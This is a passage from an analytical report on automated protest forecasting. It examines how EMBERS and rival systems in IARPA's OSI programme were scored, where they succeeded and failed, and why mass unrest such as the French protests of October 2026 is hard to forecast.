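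The scorer pairs alerts with protests every month, including alerts left unmatched the month before. Alerts that remain unmatched lower precision, and unmatched protests lower recall. The average quality score covers only matched pairs, so a system could have a high quality score and still send many false alarms.

### Why busy places are easy

The more protests a country has, the easier it is for an alert to find a match by luck. If matching protests occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given period is:

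chance = 1 − e^(−rate × days)

A window of seven days on either side of the predicted date covers 15 days, including the date itself. At 0.2 protests a day, or one every five days, the window contains three protests on average, and even a date picked at random has a 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent, chance of falling within seven days of at least one.

| Rate of matching protests | Same day | Within 1 day | Within 3 days | Within 7 days |
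|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 50 days | 2% | 6% | 13% | 26% |
| One every 5 days | 18% | 45% | 75% | 95% |
| One a day | 63% | 95% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

Real protests come in waves, so the chance for a random date would be somewhat lower than this. But real rates were often much higher. Compton and colleagues used a list of 4,825 protests, about 32 a day, that newspapers in the ten countries reported between July and November 2013. Mexico accounted for about a quarter of the GSR, which suggests roughly eight protests a day there and about 120 in a 15-day window.

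With no limit on distance, almost any alert for Mexico would have over a hundred eligible protests, and it could go unmatched only if other alerts were matched to all of them. If a system sent about 120 alerts for Mexico in those 15 days, nearly all of them could be matched, whichever towns they named. So in a country with many protests, precision and recall mainly show whether the system sent about the right number of alerts, and only the quality score shows whether it got the details right.

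The quality score also rises when an alert could be matched with more protests. Suppose three in ten protests involve the population that an alert names. With one eligible protest, the alert has a 30 per cent chance of getting the population right. With ten, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent, although that protest may be matched with another alert. Broad categories also raise the score, because a march against corruption and one over abortion law could both have "other government policies" as their reason.

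### What stricter rules change

The 300-kilometre rule removes many of these lucky matches in a large country, since an alert for Tijuana can no longer match a protest in Mexico City. It does much less in a small country such as El Salvador, which is less than 300 kilometres long, so every protest is close enough to match any alert there. It also helps little around capitals, where many protests take place close together.

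In their paper on planned protests, Muthiah and colleagues applied the distance rule and narrowed the date window step by step from seven days to one. They scored quality on date and place alone. Average quality fell only gradually, but the average includes only alerts that still had a match, so it does not show how many alerts lost their match.

Their alerts were on average 1.19 days and 45 kilometres from the protests they matched. If protests occurred evenly across the permitted window and area, a randomly chosen one would be about 3.7 days and 200 kilometres away. Part of this gap arises because the scoring favours close matches and protests are concentrated in big cities.

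Compton and colleagues set a much harder test for the rival HRL system, in which a forecast had to give the exact date and a location within 100 kilometres of the protest. Of 2,596 forecasts, 1,192 (46 per cent) passed. When they replaced the newspaper list with GDELT's automated records, only 583 (22 per cent) did. The choice of list can matter as much as the matching rule. Even this test is easy in a city that averages one protest a day, where a random date would be right 63 per cent of the time.

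### Comparing a system with the base rate

Another remedy is to keep the same rules and also score a base-rate model under them. That model has the same chances of lucky matches, so the gap between the two scores better measures what the system adds.

EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher on quality than the base-rate model when the rules allowed matches anywhere in the country, and 1.0 points higher under the 300-kilometre rule. This suggests that knowing how often protests happen was enough to achieve most of EMBERS's score under the looser rules, and that EMBERS's information about places mattered more than those scores indicated. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give few details of the comparison, for lack of space.

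Perfect scores are harder to get by luck, because the date, city, population, reason and violence must all be right. Muthiah and colleagues report that EMBERS had almost twice as many perfect scores as the base-rate model in 2013. The number of perfect scores also rises with the number of alerts, so the comparison is fair only if both systems sent similar numbers of alerts.

To test forecasts of unusual protests, the EMBERS team made a version of the GSR without routine protests. They counted the previous three months' protests by country, population and reason, and used the counts to estimate how many of each combination to expect in the current month. They kept a combination only if its count for the current month exceeded the estimate by more than five standard deviations. For example, if they expected 4 protests by Venezuela's education sector over government policy, with a standard deviation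 of 2, they would keep that combination only if there were more than 14.

EMBERS's quality score was nearly 0.5 points higher than the base-rate model's in months with major uprisings, such as June 2013. In ordinary months, such as November 2013, the two scores were about the same.

A model based on three months of past protests is a weak baseline during an uprising, because it takes weeks to reflect the change. A forecast that this week will resemble last week would be harder to beat. The shorter list also includes all of a month's protests in each unusual combination, so a system that detected an uprising only in its second week could still match most of them.

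## How accurate the protest forecasts were

EMBERS met most of the targets IARPA had set, but it never reached the one for quality. Muthiah and colleagues give its results at the end of each year of OSI. The targets are in brackets:

| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time in days | 3.89 (1) | 7.54 (3) | 9.76 (7) |
| Probability score | 0.72 (0.60) | 0.89 (0.70) | 0.88 (0.85) |
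| Quality score | 2.57 (3.0) | 3.1 (3.25) | 3.4 (3.5) |
| Precision | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.94 (0.65) | 0.87 (0.80) |
| Recall | 0.80 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.79 (0.80) |

MITRE scored these forecasts live, so the results are much better evidence than a test on past data. Lead time beat its target every year, but quality was always below target, although the gap narrowed from 0.43 to 0.10. The final recall figure was 0.01 below target.

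Precision rose sharply in the second year while recall fell, probably because EMBERS was sending fewer alerts. The scorer pairs alerts and protests one to one, so dividing recall by precision gives the approximate number of alerts per protest. That number was 1.36 at month 12, 0.69 at month 24 and 0.91 at month 36.

The system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also rose from 0.68 to 0.77 and then to 0.83. Some of that rise may have come only from the number of alerts moving closer to the number of protests, which raises F1 a lot when the matching rules are loose.

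Figures for individual countries suggest how loose the matching rules were. Ramakrishnan and colleagues published a breakdown for one month, and either precision or recall was 1.00 in seven of the ten countries. In Brazil, EMBERS sent more than two alerts for every protest, so every protest was matched but more than half the alerts were not. In Paraguay, it sent about two alerts for every three protests, and every alert was matched. This is the pattern to expect if almost any alert can match almost any protest in the same country.

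EMBERS's probability scores at months 12, 24 and 36 were worse than it would have got by giving every alert the same probability, p, equal to its precision that month. The score for doing that is 1 − p × (1 − p), which would have been 0.76 at month 12, against EMBERS's 0.72, then 0.94 against 0.89 at month 24 and 0.89 against 0.88 at month 36. Nobody knows a month's precision in advance, but the previous month's is a reasonable guess. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that alerts with higher probabilities were more likely to match a protest, so the probabilities did help to rank the alerts, though their exact values were less reliable.

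### The "80 to 90 percent" claim

In March 2015 *Newsweek* reported that 80 to 90 per cent of EMBERS's forecasts since April 2012 had been accurate. That range fits the precision at month 36, but not the precision of 0.59 at month 12. EMBERS also sent no alerts until November 2012.

The word "accurate" is a bigger problem, because a reader would take it to mean that the forecast protest happened. For OSI's precision score, an alert was correct if MITRE could pair it with a protest in the same country within a week of the predicted date. Goodman's *Newsweek* article also reports a more careful view from Matheny, who said that EMBERS was nearly perfect at predicting that events would happen but still needed work on the details.

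Alerts with every detail right were much rarer. Muthiah and colleagues chart the number of perfect scores in each month from April to November 2013, and the chart's scale ends at 70, so no month had more than that. Newspapers in the ten countries reported about 965 protests a month in the second half of that period, according to the list that Compton and colleagues used. EMBERS therefore correctly forecast the date, city, population, reason and level of violence for at most about 7 per cent of protests.

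### Where the long lead times came from

Muthiah and colleagues call lead time the easiest target. They credit planned protests, which organisers sometimes announce several weeks ahead.

Announcements of protests explain only part of the system's lead time. In March 2014 the planned protest model had an average lead time of 4.08 days, according to Muthiah and colleagues. The models based on word counts and cascades forecast only a day or two ahead. Yet the whole system's lead time averaged 8.88 days in the month for which Ramakrishnan and colleagues published results.

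The baseline model probably accounted for much of the difference. It used only past protests and always issued alerts two weeks ahead. If its successful alerts had an average lead of 15 days and all the others had 4, the baseline would have had to produce about 44 per cent of the matches for the overall average to be 8.88 days. Forecasting two weeks ahead that the mothers of the disappeared will be in their usual square gives a long lead but no new information.

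### How much EMBERS added to history

In that published month, the complete system had an average quality score of 3.11, compared with 3.0 for the baseline model alone. The baseline scored higher than the complete system in five of the ten countries: Argentina, Chile, Colombia, El Salvador and Mexico.

This comparison is a little unfair to EMBERS. The baseline predicted only recurring protests, which are the easiest to describe correctly, and the quality score ignores the protests the baseline missed. EMBERS used the other models to catch more protests. Some also predicted the details better in particular countries. In Brazil, dynamic query expansion, which learned new protest words from tweets, scored 3.31 against the baseline's 3.0.

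The base-rate model is a fairer comparison because it was not limited to recurring protests. EMBERS's advantage over it rose to 1.0 points under strict rules about location and was close to zero in quiet months. So most of the value of reading tweets and articles came from identifying the right town and detecting when something unusual was happening.

The team's test for unusually common kinds of protest used a method called maximum entropy to estimate how many of each kind to expect. The program took the totals from the previous three months for every pair of features, such as protests by Venezuela's education sector, Venezuelan protests over wages, and protests over wages by the education sector in all ten countries. It then spread the protests among the different kinds as evenly as those totals allowed, and scaled the result to the current month's number of protests.

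Because of the scaling, the test detects changes in the mix of protests but not in their number. If every kind of protest doubled in every country, the test would not flag the increase as surprising.

Muthiah and colleagues list 13 surges that met the test's criteria, including Brazil in June 2013 and the Venezuelan student protests. They report that EMBERS consistently forecast these surges and that the base-rate model could not. This is good evidence that EMBERS did more than repeat the past three months, but some of the surges were not very surprising by the time they met the criteria. Four were part of a wave already listed the month before, and another was the protests around the 2014 World Cup in Brazil, a tournament scheduled well in advance. The comparison also measures only recall, so it does not show how many false alarms EMBERS raised.

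### What social media added

The team also removed one kind of source at a time and measured how the results changed:

| Sources removed | Quality | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and blogs | −16% | −55% | +35% | −14% |
| Social media | +8% | +30% | +79% | −33% |

An earlier version of the same paper labels the rows by the sources that remained, which makes the table easy to read backwards.

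Without Twitter and Facebook, EMBERS missed many more protests, but its remaining alerts were more precise and came sooner. Muthiah and colleagues explain that social media is mostly daily chatter, while calls to protest often appear in the traditional media. For example, a union that wants a big turnout for a strike will usually tell the newspapers.

Suppose there are 100 protests, and the full system sends 120 alerts, 60 of which match a protest. Its precision is 50 per cent and its recall 60 per cent. Going by the percentages in the table, the system without social media would match about 40 protests with only 45 alerts. Social media therefore adds about 20 matched protests and 75 alerts. An analyst who wants to miss as few protests as possible might accept the extra alerts, but one who has time for only a few alerts a day would be better off using the system without social media.

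The paper gives only percentage changes, not the scores behind them. Precision can't exceed 100 per cent, so it can rise by 79 per cent only if it starts below 56 per cent. EMBERS's precision was higher than that in all three annual results. The test must therefore have used a different period or a different set-up, perhaps one that sent more alerts. The effect on the system that MITRE scored may have been smaller.

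The planned protest model gives a different picture of Twitter. These are its results for March 2014:

| Source | Precision | Recall | Lead time in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and blogs | 0.69 | 0.35 | 4.57 |
| Twitter | 0.97 | 0.15 | 2.82 |
| Facebook | 0.74 | 0.03 | 2.44 |
| All combined | 0.73 | 0.51 | 4.08 |

Twitter was by far the most precise source here, probably because this model used only tweets that announced a future protest and had at least 20 retweets. If so, most of the false alarms from social media came from the models that looked for patterns in general talk about protests. A tweet saying where and when people will march is much stronger evidence than a rise in tweets containing "marcha".

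The recalls of the three sources add up to 0.53, and their combined recall is 0.51, so the sources rarely found the same protests. Twitter's recall varied widely by country. Twitter caught 33 per cent of the protests in Venezuela, where students were protesting against the government that month, but only 2 per cent in Mexico. The model produced no alerts from Twitter for Brazil.

### Hits and misses

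Muthiah and colleagues describe several waves of protest that EMBERS forecast well and three occasions when it failed. They chose the cases themselves and judge most of them by comparing the number of alerts with the number of protests over time. The two numbers can match closely even if the alerts name the wrong towns. During a long wave, a system could also get a fairly close match just by forecasting that tomorrow will be like today.

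Brazil's June 2013 protests began when bus fares rose from 3.00 to 3.20 reais and grew into the largest in the country's recent history. In 2014 Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote that EMBERS had successfully forecast both the rise and the fall in the number of protests. According to the later review, however, EMBERS missed the start. Once the protests were under way, it forecast that they would become many times more frequent and involve the general population, and that many would take place in the cities hosting football's Confederations Cup.

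About 68 per cent of EMBERS's alerts in this period came from the planned protest model, so it was mostly finding announcements of protests. Some of the successes are only approximate. Mass protests took place in Rio de Janeiro and Salvador on 30 June, the last day of the tournament, but the alerts that the review counts as predicting them were for 28 and 29 June in Rio and 29 June in Salvador.

The system that HRL Laboratories built for OSI also forecast too few protests in the first wave, but it predicted the large increase in late June. Two teams using different methods both missed the start, which suggests that the public data contained few signs of it.

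EMBERS probably had its best result in Venezuela in February and March 2014, when protests became more frequent and more violent after an attempted rape on a campus in San Cristóbal, near the Colombian border. The system picked up some of the first calls to protest in and around the city, and correctly forecast that the education sector would take part and that there would be violence. It then followed the protests as they spread across the country, issuing more alerts per day as the number of protests rose.

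On 26 September 2014, police in Mexico fired on student protesters, and 43 students disappeared. EMBERS forecast the rise in protests in early October about three days ahead but underestimated the peak on 8 October. It missed further surges on 13 and 22 October but forecast those on 29 October and in early November.

EMBERS forecast a nationwide protest for 1 December but failed to identify the cities, partly because it could not recognise "#1Dmx" as a date. Only afterwards, by going through the material by hand, did the team work out that the protesters had chosen the second anniversary of President Enrique Peña Nieto's inauguration.

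EMBERS forecast the start of a strike by lorry drivers in Colombia in February 2015 that lasted about a month, but it predicted more protests than took place on 11 and 12 February.

In March 2015, about a million people in Brazil demonstrated against President Dilma Rousseff after a bribery scandal at Petrobras, the state oil company. EMBERS detected the start of the protests but missed their sudden growth. The team blamed its date rules, which it had translated from Spanish into Portuguese.

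One of its examples is an article published on 1 February that said protesters would return "em catorze dias" (in fourteen days). The program found no date in it. After language experts corrected the rules, the program correctly gave 15 February.

The two Brazilian failures had different causes, though they look alike on a chart. In June 2013 there was little public notice of the first protests, so a better program might not have helped. In 2015 people had announced the protests, but EMBERS could not read the announcements. The team fixed this too late for the forecasts, and a live system will keep running into new hashtags and ways of writing dates.

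### The other OSI teams

HRL's system also made 6,596 live forecasts between December 2012 and March 2014, with an average lead time of 3.81 days, close to that of EMBERS's planned protest model. Compton and colleagues treated social media as a source of news, looking for individual posts that announced protests instead of measuring the mood of millions of users.

The researchers checked 2,859 of the posts the system had selected and found that only 108 were about something else, such as sport or concerts. But fewer than half of the forecasts they tested matched a newspaper report under their strict rule on date and place. The other forecasts may have had the wrong place or date, or the protest may have been cancelled or too small for newspapers to report. Even if each successful forecast matched a different protest, the system would have forecast only about a quarter of the 4,825 protests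 on the list.

The system used the blogging site Tumblr as well as Twitter, but Tumblr added little. Only 138 of the 2,596 forecasts in the test relied on Tumblr alone, and 56 of those matched a report.

The third team, Raytheon BBN, counted how often people used words such as "protesta" and found that the counts rose and fell with unrest in a region. Goodman gives no scores for BBN's system. EMBERS did best in the contest and later took in several members of the other teams. BBN later built some of EMBERS's social media models.

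Discussing the move beyond Latin America, BBN's Scott Miller told Goodman in 2015, "Right now, our Middle East predictions are not there yet."

### Mercury

IARPA's next forecasting programme, Mercury, used intercepted foreign communications and concentrated on Arabic-speaking countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The programme's page lists military and terrorist activity, political crises and disease outbreaks as the events to forecast, but gives no results.

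There was also a public contest, the Mercury Challenge, which IARPA (2018) announced that July. Competitors had to build automated systems using public data, including the ICEWS event records. FedScoop's *This challenge seeks to leverage machine learning to predict regional unrest* lists three tasks:

- protests and other civil unrest in Egypt and Jordan
- military activity in those two countries and Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Syria, Qatar, Lebanon and Bahrain
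- the weekly number of cases of MERS, a respiratory disease, in Saudi Arabia

The prizes totalled $100,000, and the three scoring rounds ran from August 2018 to the end of April 2019. The scoring resembled OSI's, with marks for event type, date, place and lead time, according to ExecutiveGov.

This could have been a valuable test, since many teams made live forecasts for the region where the Arab Spring took place. IARPA was due to name the winners by spring 2019, but it does not appear to have published their scores. The best evidence about live forecasts of protests therefore still comes from Latin America between 2012 and 2015.

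### Tests on past data

Most other studies test a model on past events. In *Using Social Media To Predict the Future* (2017), Phillips, Dowling and colleagues reviewed about a decade of research and warned that some protest models had learned from periods of heavy unrest, so it was unclear how useful they would be in normal times. They also found little work on protests in Western countries, so the results from Latin America may be a poor guide to cities in the United States.

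Social media posts are most useful for forecasting a protest when the people writing them already know about it. The review makes a comparison with football. Fans know when a match will take place, and researchers could use social media to predict the time to within eight hours, up to six days ahead. But fans don't know who will win, and an attempt to predict the winners at the 2014 World Cup from tweets did no better than chance in the early matches.

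The best-known retrospective study, *Predicting Crowd Behavior with Big Public Data* (Kallus, 2014), forecast whether each of 18 countries would have a significant protest in the next three days. Its model used reports of past and future events that the company Recorded Future had extracted from more than 300,000 online sources in seven languages. Kallus trained the model on data up to 5 March 2013 and tested it on the following four months, which included the mass protests in Egypt that led to the military coup of July 2013.

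A protest was significant if it received far more news coverage than was usual for that country. This definition sensibly excludes routine protests, which dominated the scores in OSI. Under it, only about 6 per cent of three-day periods had a significant protest, so always forecasting "no protest" would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Kallus therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of protest periods forecast correctly and the share of quiet periods forecast correctly. Always forecasting "no protest" scores 0 per cent on the first and 100 per cent on the second, for a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent.

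He also compared the model with a forecast that the next few days would be like today, which is a better baseline during an uprising than EMBERS's base-rate model.

Kallus concluded that social media could help to predict major protests, and that tweets mentioning a future date were especially useful. He gives the example of a violent protest in Beirut on 9 June 2013 against Hezbollah's role in the Syrian war. By 5 June, people on Twitter were calling for it and giving the date, time and place. The main advance news report he found appeared in an Algerian outlet the day before the protest. Twitter therefore gave an earlier warning than the news, unlike in the EMBERS test. One difference is that EMBERS followed the local press closely, including reports of strikes by unions that announce their plans to journalists.

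The test relied on hindsight, which is a common weakness. Kallus set the threshold for a significant protest by checking which value picked out the largest protests, and he chose Egypt as his main case after the coup. For most of its results, the system also forecast only the country and a three-day period, which is much easier than forecasting the city and day.

Another study of Egypt supports a similar conclusion about announcements. It tested several possible warning signs on Twitter during the Arab Spring and found clear support for only one, a rise in posts that explicitly looked ahead to a coming protest. The general amount of political activity did not help predict protests. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026), a paper on forecasting roadblocks in Bolivia, summarises this result.

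In their own test, they examined whether news improves on forecasts from seasonal patterns. For each of 1,762 days up to June 2026, they trained their models only on earlier data and forecast whether protesters would block any of six major roads over the following week. For forecasts one day ahead, a model of weekly and yearly patterns had a Brier score of 0.247, where lower is better. Adding the content of news headlines cut the score to 0.220, an improvement of 10.9 per cent.

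The seasonal model is easy to beat, however. There were roadblocks on about 40 per cent of days, so forecasting a 40 per cent chance every day would give a Brier score of 0.24 (0.4 × 0.6), slightly better than the seasonal model's. The model with news is only about 8 per cent better than that constant forecast. It also covers the six roads together, because more than 90 per cent of the headlines did not name the road, so a haulage company would learn that a roadblock was likely somewhere in the country but not which route to avoid.

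Recent events were a much stronger signal in *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025), a retrospective study of the 2024 uprising. One of its models drew more than 91 per cent of its predictive power from a measure of recent excessive force against protesters. The authors see this as a sign that repression provoked further protest. It may have, but the measure also indicates that protests were already happening, because police can use force against protesters only when people are protesting.

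Neither of these newer studies isolates the effect of social media. The EMBERS removal test is still the most direct evidence of what social media adds to news and history, though its data are now more than ten years old.

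## Why some unrest gives little warning

EMBERS and its rival from HRL Laboratories both missed the start of Brazil's June 2013 protests. ICEWS did worst on domestic political crises, the category that would probably have covered the uprising in Egypt. Better data might have helped, but there is also a theoretical argument that the start of mass unrest is hard to forecast however much a forecaster knows about people's grievances. People decide whether to join partly based on how many others have, so a tiny difference at the beginning can determine whether mass unrest follows.

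### A crowd of 100

The sociologist Granovetter (1978) set out the classic threshold model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. In it, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. A bigger riot is safer to join because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter, so cautious people have high thresholds. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone.

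Imagine 100 people in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins. That makes two rioters, enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If one person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, someone would still break the first window, but nobody would join a lone rioter, so the riot would end there.

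The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. No opinion poll or count of angry tweets could tell them apart. The general rule is:

share rioting next = share of people whose threshold is no higher than the share rioting now

The riot stops growing when the share of people rioting equals the share whose thresholds have been met. Its final size therefore depends on how thresholds are spread out, and the average can be a poor guide. Granovetter also modelled crowds of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people rioted when the standard deviation was just below 12.2, and nearly all 100 did when it was just above.

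Even someone who knew every threshold in a city would have trouble predicting a riot, because different people turn up on different days. Suppose thresholds from 0 to 99 per cent are equally common, and 100 random residents gather. In 37 per cent of such crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nothing happens. In another 14 per cent, exactly one person has a threshold of 0 but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. About half of the crowds therefore do almost nothing, although the thresholds across the city are the same every time.

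A measure of average anger can therefore stay flat while a riot goes from impossible to likely. Knowing how many people would riot first and who would follow them would be more useful, but few people say in advance what they would do.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found a weakness in this argument. Granovetter's people follow their thresholds exactly, whereas real people sometimes join early or hold back. The researchers simulated crowds in which each person's chance of taking part is:

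probability = 1 / (1 + e^(m × (T − L)))

T is the person's threshold and L is the percentage already taking part. A lower m means more random behaviour. With m at 0.2, one of the values in the simulations, about four people in Granovetter's second crowd would act in the first round by chance, which is enough to get past the missing threshold of 1. With chance behaviour included, most of the unpredictability disappeared in the simulations, and its effects were stronger in larger groups.

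Neither article tested its model on real crowds, but if real crowds behave like this, whether a protest happens should depend more on how much people want one, which would help forecasters. The date would still be hard to forecast, because where nobody is willing to go first, a protest can't start until someone acts out of character. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that such moments may explain surprises like the Arab Spring.

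### Opinions people hide

People may also publicly support a repressive government they privately dislike, because they could lose their jobs or their freedom if they opposed it. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Neighbours see only the public support, conclude that opposition is rare, and keep quiet too.

Suppose 80 of 100 people want the government gone but only one says so. A system that scans public posts will find almost no opposition. Then a small event, such as an unpopular arrest, makes a few people slightly bolder. They speak out, others discover that they are not alone, and within days most of the 80 openly oppose the government. Their opposition shows up in posts at about the same time as the protests begin, which is too late for a warning.

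Macy and Evtushenko note that scholars have used this idea to explain why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union surprised almost everyone. Kuran adds that after a revolution, people have reason to falsely claim that they had always opposed the old regime. These claims make the revolution look more predictable in hindsight than it was.

Anonymous accounts and private chat groups let people complain at less risk, which probably weakens Kuran's argument only in part. Someone can post insults about the president every night and still have a threshold of 90. Muthiah and colleagues similarly argue that polls show little about how strongly people feel, because answering one takes almost no effort, whereas organising or joining a protest takes much more. This fits the study of Twitter during the Arab Spring, which found that posts about a coming protest were useful for forecasting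 but the general amount of political activity was not.

In private online groups, people learn that others agree with them and can plan together, but a forecaster limited to open source data sees none of this. The internet may therefore help people start an uprising without making it much easier to forecast.

### Known and unknown causes and dates

After nearly four years of running EMBERS, Muthiah and colleagues sorted unrest by whether its cause and its timing are known in advance:

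| | Cause known | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing known** | Planned: a march organised by a trade union | Recurring: the regular protest by mothers of the disappeared in Argentina |
| **Timing unknown** | Spontaneous: Brazil in June 2013 | "Black swan": the rise of Islamic State in Iraq and Syria |

EMBERS could forecast planned protests from announcements and recurring protests from records of past ones. Spontaneous protests were much harder to forecast. An analyst might know that Brazilians were angry about corruption and poor government, but would also have to predict which fare rise or video of police brutality would bring them onto the streets. If a country has 200 such incidents a year and two of them set off mass protests, a system that issues a warning after every incident has a precision of 1 per cent. The EMBERS team left this problem to future research. It doubted that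 anyone could forecast the start of a black swan event, but thought models should be able to follow one that had begun.

The categories are less tidy than they look in the table. The mothers of the disappeared protest for a well-known reason, so "cause unknown" is an odd label for them. The team also writes that the largest protests are planned, yet its example of a spontaneous event is the Brazilian protests, which it calls the largest in the country's recent history.

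Both descriptions of Brazil can be right, because a wave of protest can start spontaneously and then become organised. EMBERS could follow the later marches because by then people were publishing dates and places.

### What forecasters can still do

Under threshold models, growth may also be easier to forecast than onset because turnout gives evidence of people's thresholds. If 5,000 people march on Monday and 20,000 on Wednesday, many of the extra 15,000 were probably waiting to see a crowd. But Wednesday's march doesn't show how many people are waiting for a crowd of 20,000. A system can therefore track a wave of protests fairly well and still misjudge its peak. In Mexico in late 2014, EMBERS forecast the rise in protests in early October but not the size of the spike on 1 December.

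Forecasters can also estimate which countries are at risk without naming a date. If they give one country a 5 per cent chance of a crisis this year, the outcome there can't prove them wrong. But if 20 countries have the same forecast, about one of them should have a crisis each year, and scorers can check this over time. Such estimates help a foreign ministry decide where to prepare, but not when to evacuate an embassy. They can also be badly wrong, as the Duke team's forecast for Syria was.

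Organisers announce many protests in advance, which is the best practical answer to the theory. An announcement gives the date but not how many people will come.

### France, 17 October 2026

In September 2026, French activists used social media to call a day of action on 17 October over the cost of living. The number of planned events was still uncertain the day before. On 15 October, *17 octobre* (Carbonnet, 2026) put it at between 250 and 1,000. On 16 October, the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, said he expected 250 actions and 80 gatherings (LCP, *Manifestation du 17 octobre*, 2026). An interview with a sociologist, reposted that day as *Mobilisation du 17 octobre* (Réseau Bastille, 2026), gives a figure of more than 750.

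The police had noticed that interest was growing. An intelligence note described in the broadcaster RTL's *Mobilisation du 17 octobre* (2026) mentioned a runaway effect and warned of sudden, poorly prepared actions, but its forecast was only 60,000 to 110,000 people outside Paris. The national forecast was 150,000 according to the newspaper *Libération*, quoted in Internazionale's *Anatomia di un fiasco* (2026), but 220,000 according to EconoTimes' *France Counts 550,000 Marchers as School and Cost Grievances Converge* (2026).

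Nuñez said that evening that about 550,000 people had taken part, according to *Around 550,000 people take part in protests across France, about 400 arrested* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The CGT, a trade union that joined the marches, claimed 800,000, according to Naharnet's *France rocked by nationwide clashes, blazes and looting* (2026). The government's lower count was still 2.5 to 3.7 times its forecast.

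Most people marched peacefully, but rioters damaged or looted thousands of businesses, and police arrested about 2,400 people over the weekend. President Emmanuel Macron ordered an investigation into intelligence and planning failures, according to *How France's worst rioting in years erupted and how the government responded* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. *Commission d'enquête sur le 17 octobre* (Rios, 2026) reports that Nuñez later admitted a "lack of anticipation" to a commission of inquiry.

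A system like EMBERS would probably have scored well on 17 October. The date was public, many towns had announced events, and an OSI alert had no field for crowd size. But the police most needed to know how many people would come and how violent the protests would get.

Thresholds may explain part of the surprise. Xinhua lists farmers, climate activists, trade unions and students among the marchers, and each group that joined may have encouraged the others. Another, simpler explanation is that officials misread the evidence. The minister was expecting 250 actions when others were already counting three times as many. A better analyst might have come closer, so the case is only weak evidence that nobody could have forecast the size.

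### Forecasts that change what happens

A government that receives a warning can try to prevent the protest. If an alert says that teachers in Mérida will march over unpaid wages, officials might stop the march by paying them, arresting the union's leaders or filling the square with police. Under OSI's rules, the alert would then count as a false alarm unless MITRE could pair it with another protest, even if the teachers would have marched had the government done nothing. A system could therefore look less accurate when officials act on its alerts than when they ignore them.

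Muthiah and colleagues see a benefit in forecasts that let a government deal with a grievance in time, because the organisers may then cancel the protest or fewer people may come, which reduces disruption. A government's response can also backfire if, for example, arrests anger more people and bring them onto the streets. The forecast has then helped to cause the protest it predicted, but it still counts as a success.

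The effect on OSI's scores was probably small, because EMBERS sent its alerts to IARPA and MITRE, not to Latin American police. But governments can read public calls to protest without a forecasting system, so some of EMBERS's false alarms may have been planned protests that officials prevented.

The French protests that followed show how hard it is to measure such effects. Nuñez announced a deployment of 70,000 police and gendarmes for the next day of action, on 24 October, according to RTL's *Intraitables avec les casseurs* (2026). EconoTimes' *Interior Ministry Estimates 110,000 at Paris March Before Clashes* (2026) reports that the interior ministry counted 410,000 marchers, a quarter fewer than the week before, but that the CGT's estimate was again close to 800,000. It is therefore unclear whether turnout fell, or whether the police presence was the reason if it did.

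The minister's staff forecast violence on 31 October comparable to that of 17 October. The government again deployed 70,000 officers, and France's highest administrative court let the police move the main Paris march to the edge of the city, according to La Télé's *Manifestation en France* (2026). A calm day after such a warning could mean that the forecast was wrong or that the precautions worked.

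Scorers could reduce the problem by recording what the government did and judging those cases separately. Forecasters could also make conditional predictions, such as the expected turnout if the police allow the march and if they ban it, though scorers could check only the prediction whose condition was met. The cleanest test would be to withhold a random half of the alerts from officials and compare what happened in the two groups. Few governments would accept this, because officials would miss some warnings of violence.

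## Noise in social media data

A good filter can still return mostly irrelevant posts if relevant ones are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a day's million posts are about a real protest, and a filter catches 90 per cent of these but lets through 1 per cent of the rest. It keeps 900 relevant posts and 9,990 irrelevant ones, so its precision is about 8 per cent.

If the filter let through only 0.1 per cent of the irrelevant posts, precision would rise to 47 per cent. Adding a second filter with the original error rates instead would raise it to 89 per cent, leaving 810 relevant posts and about 100 irrelevant ones. That is why EMBERS required a protest phrase, a future date and 20 retweets together. The 89 per cent figure holds only if the two filters make unrelated mistakes, but in practice both may let through the same irrelevant post, such as a football fan's "we march to the final".

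Precision also depends on how much protest there is. In an uprising, when 100,000 of the million posts might be about protests, the original filter would have a precision of 91 per cent. Its precision is lowest in quiet periods, when an early warning would be most valuable.

Irrelevant posts do less harm to a model that only counts posts. If about 10,000 of them get through every day, give or take 100, the model can easily detect a doubling of the relevant ones from 900 to 1,800. But if a big match added 100,000 posts to the day's total, about 1,000 more irrelevant ones would get through, and the higher count could look like a similar rise in protest.

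Combining many sources, as OSI did, reduces random errors but not errors that affect many posts in the same way at the same time. Most problems with social media data are of the second kind.

### Who posts

Users of X, formerly Twitter, are not a cross-section of the public. In a survey of 5,511 US adults between January and June 2026, Pew Research Center found these differences:

| Group | Share who use X |
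|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 31% |
| Aged 65 and over | 7% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 24% |
| Income under $30,000 | 14% |
| Urban | 21% |
| Rural | 14% |

A minority of users also write a large share of the posts. Phillips and colleagues cite a set of tweets about German politics in which 3.9 per cent of users wrote 44.3 per cent of the total. Counting each user once reduces this problem, but it can't show what people who never post think.

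Pollsters usually correct an unbalanced sample by reweighting it:

weight of a group = its share of the population / its share of the sample

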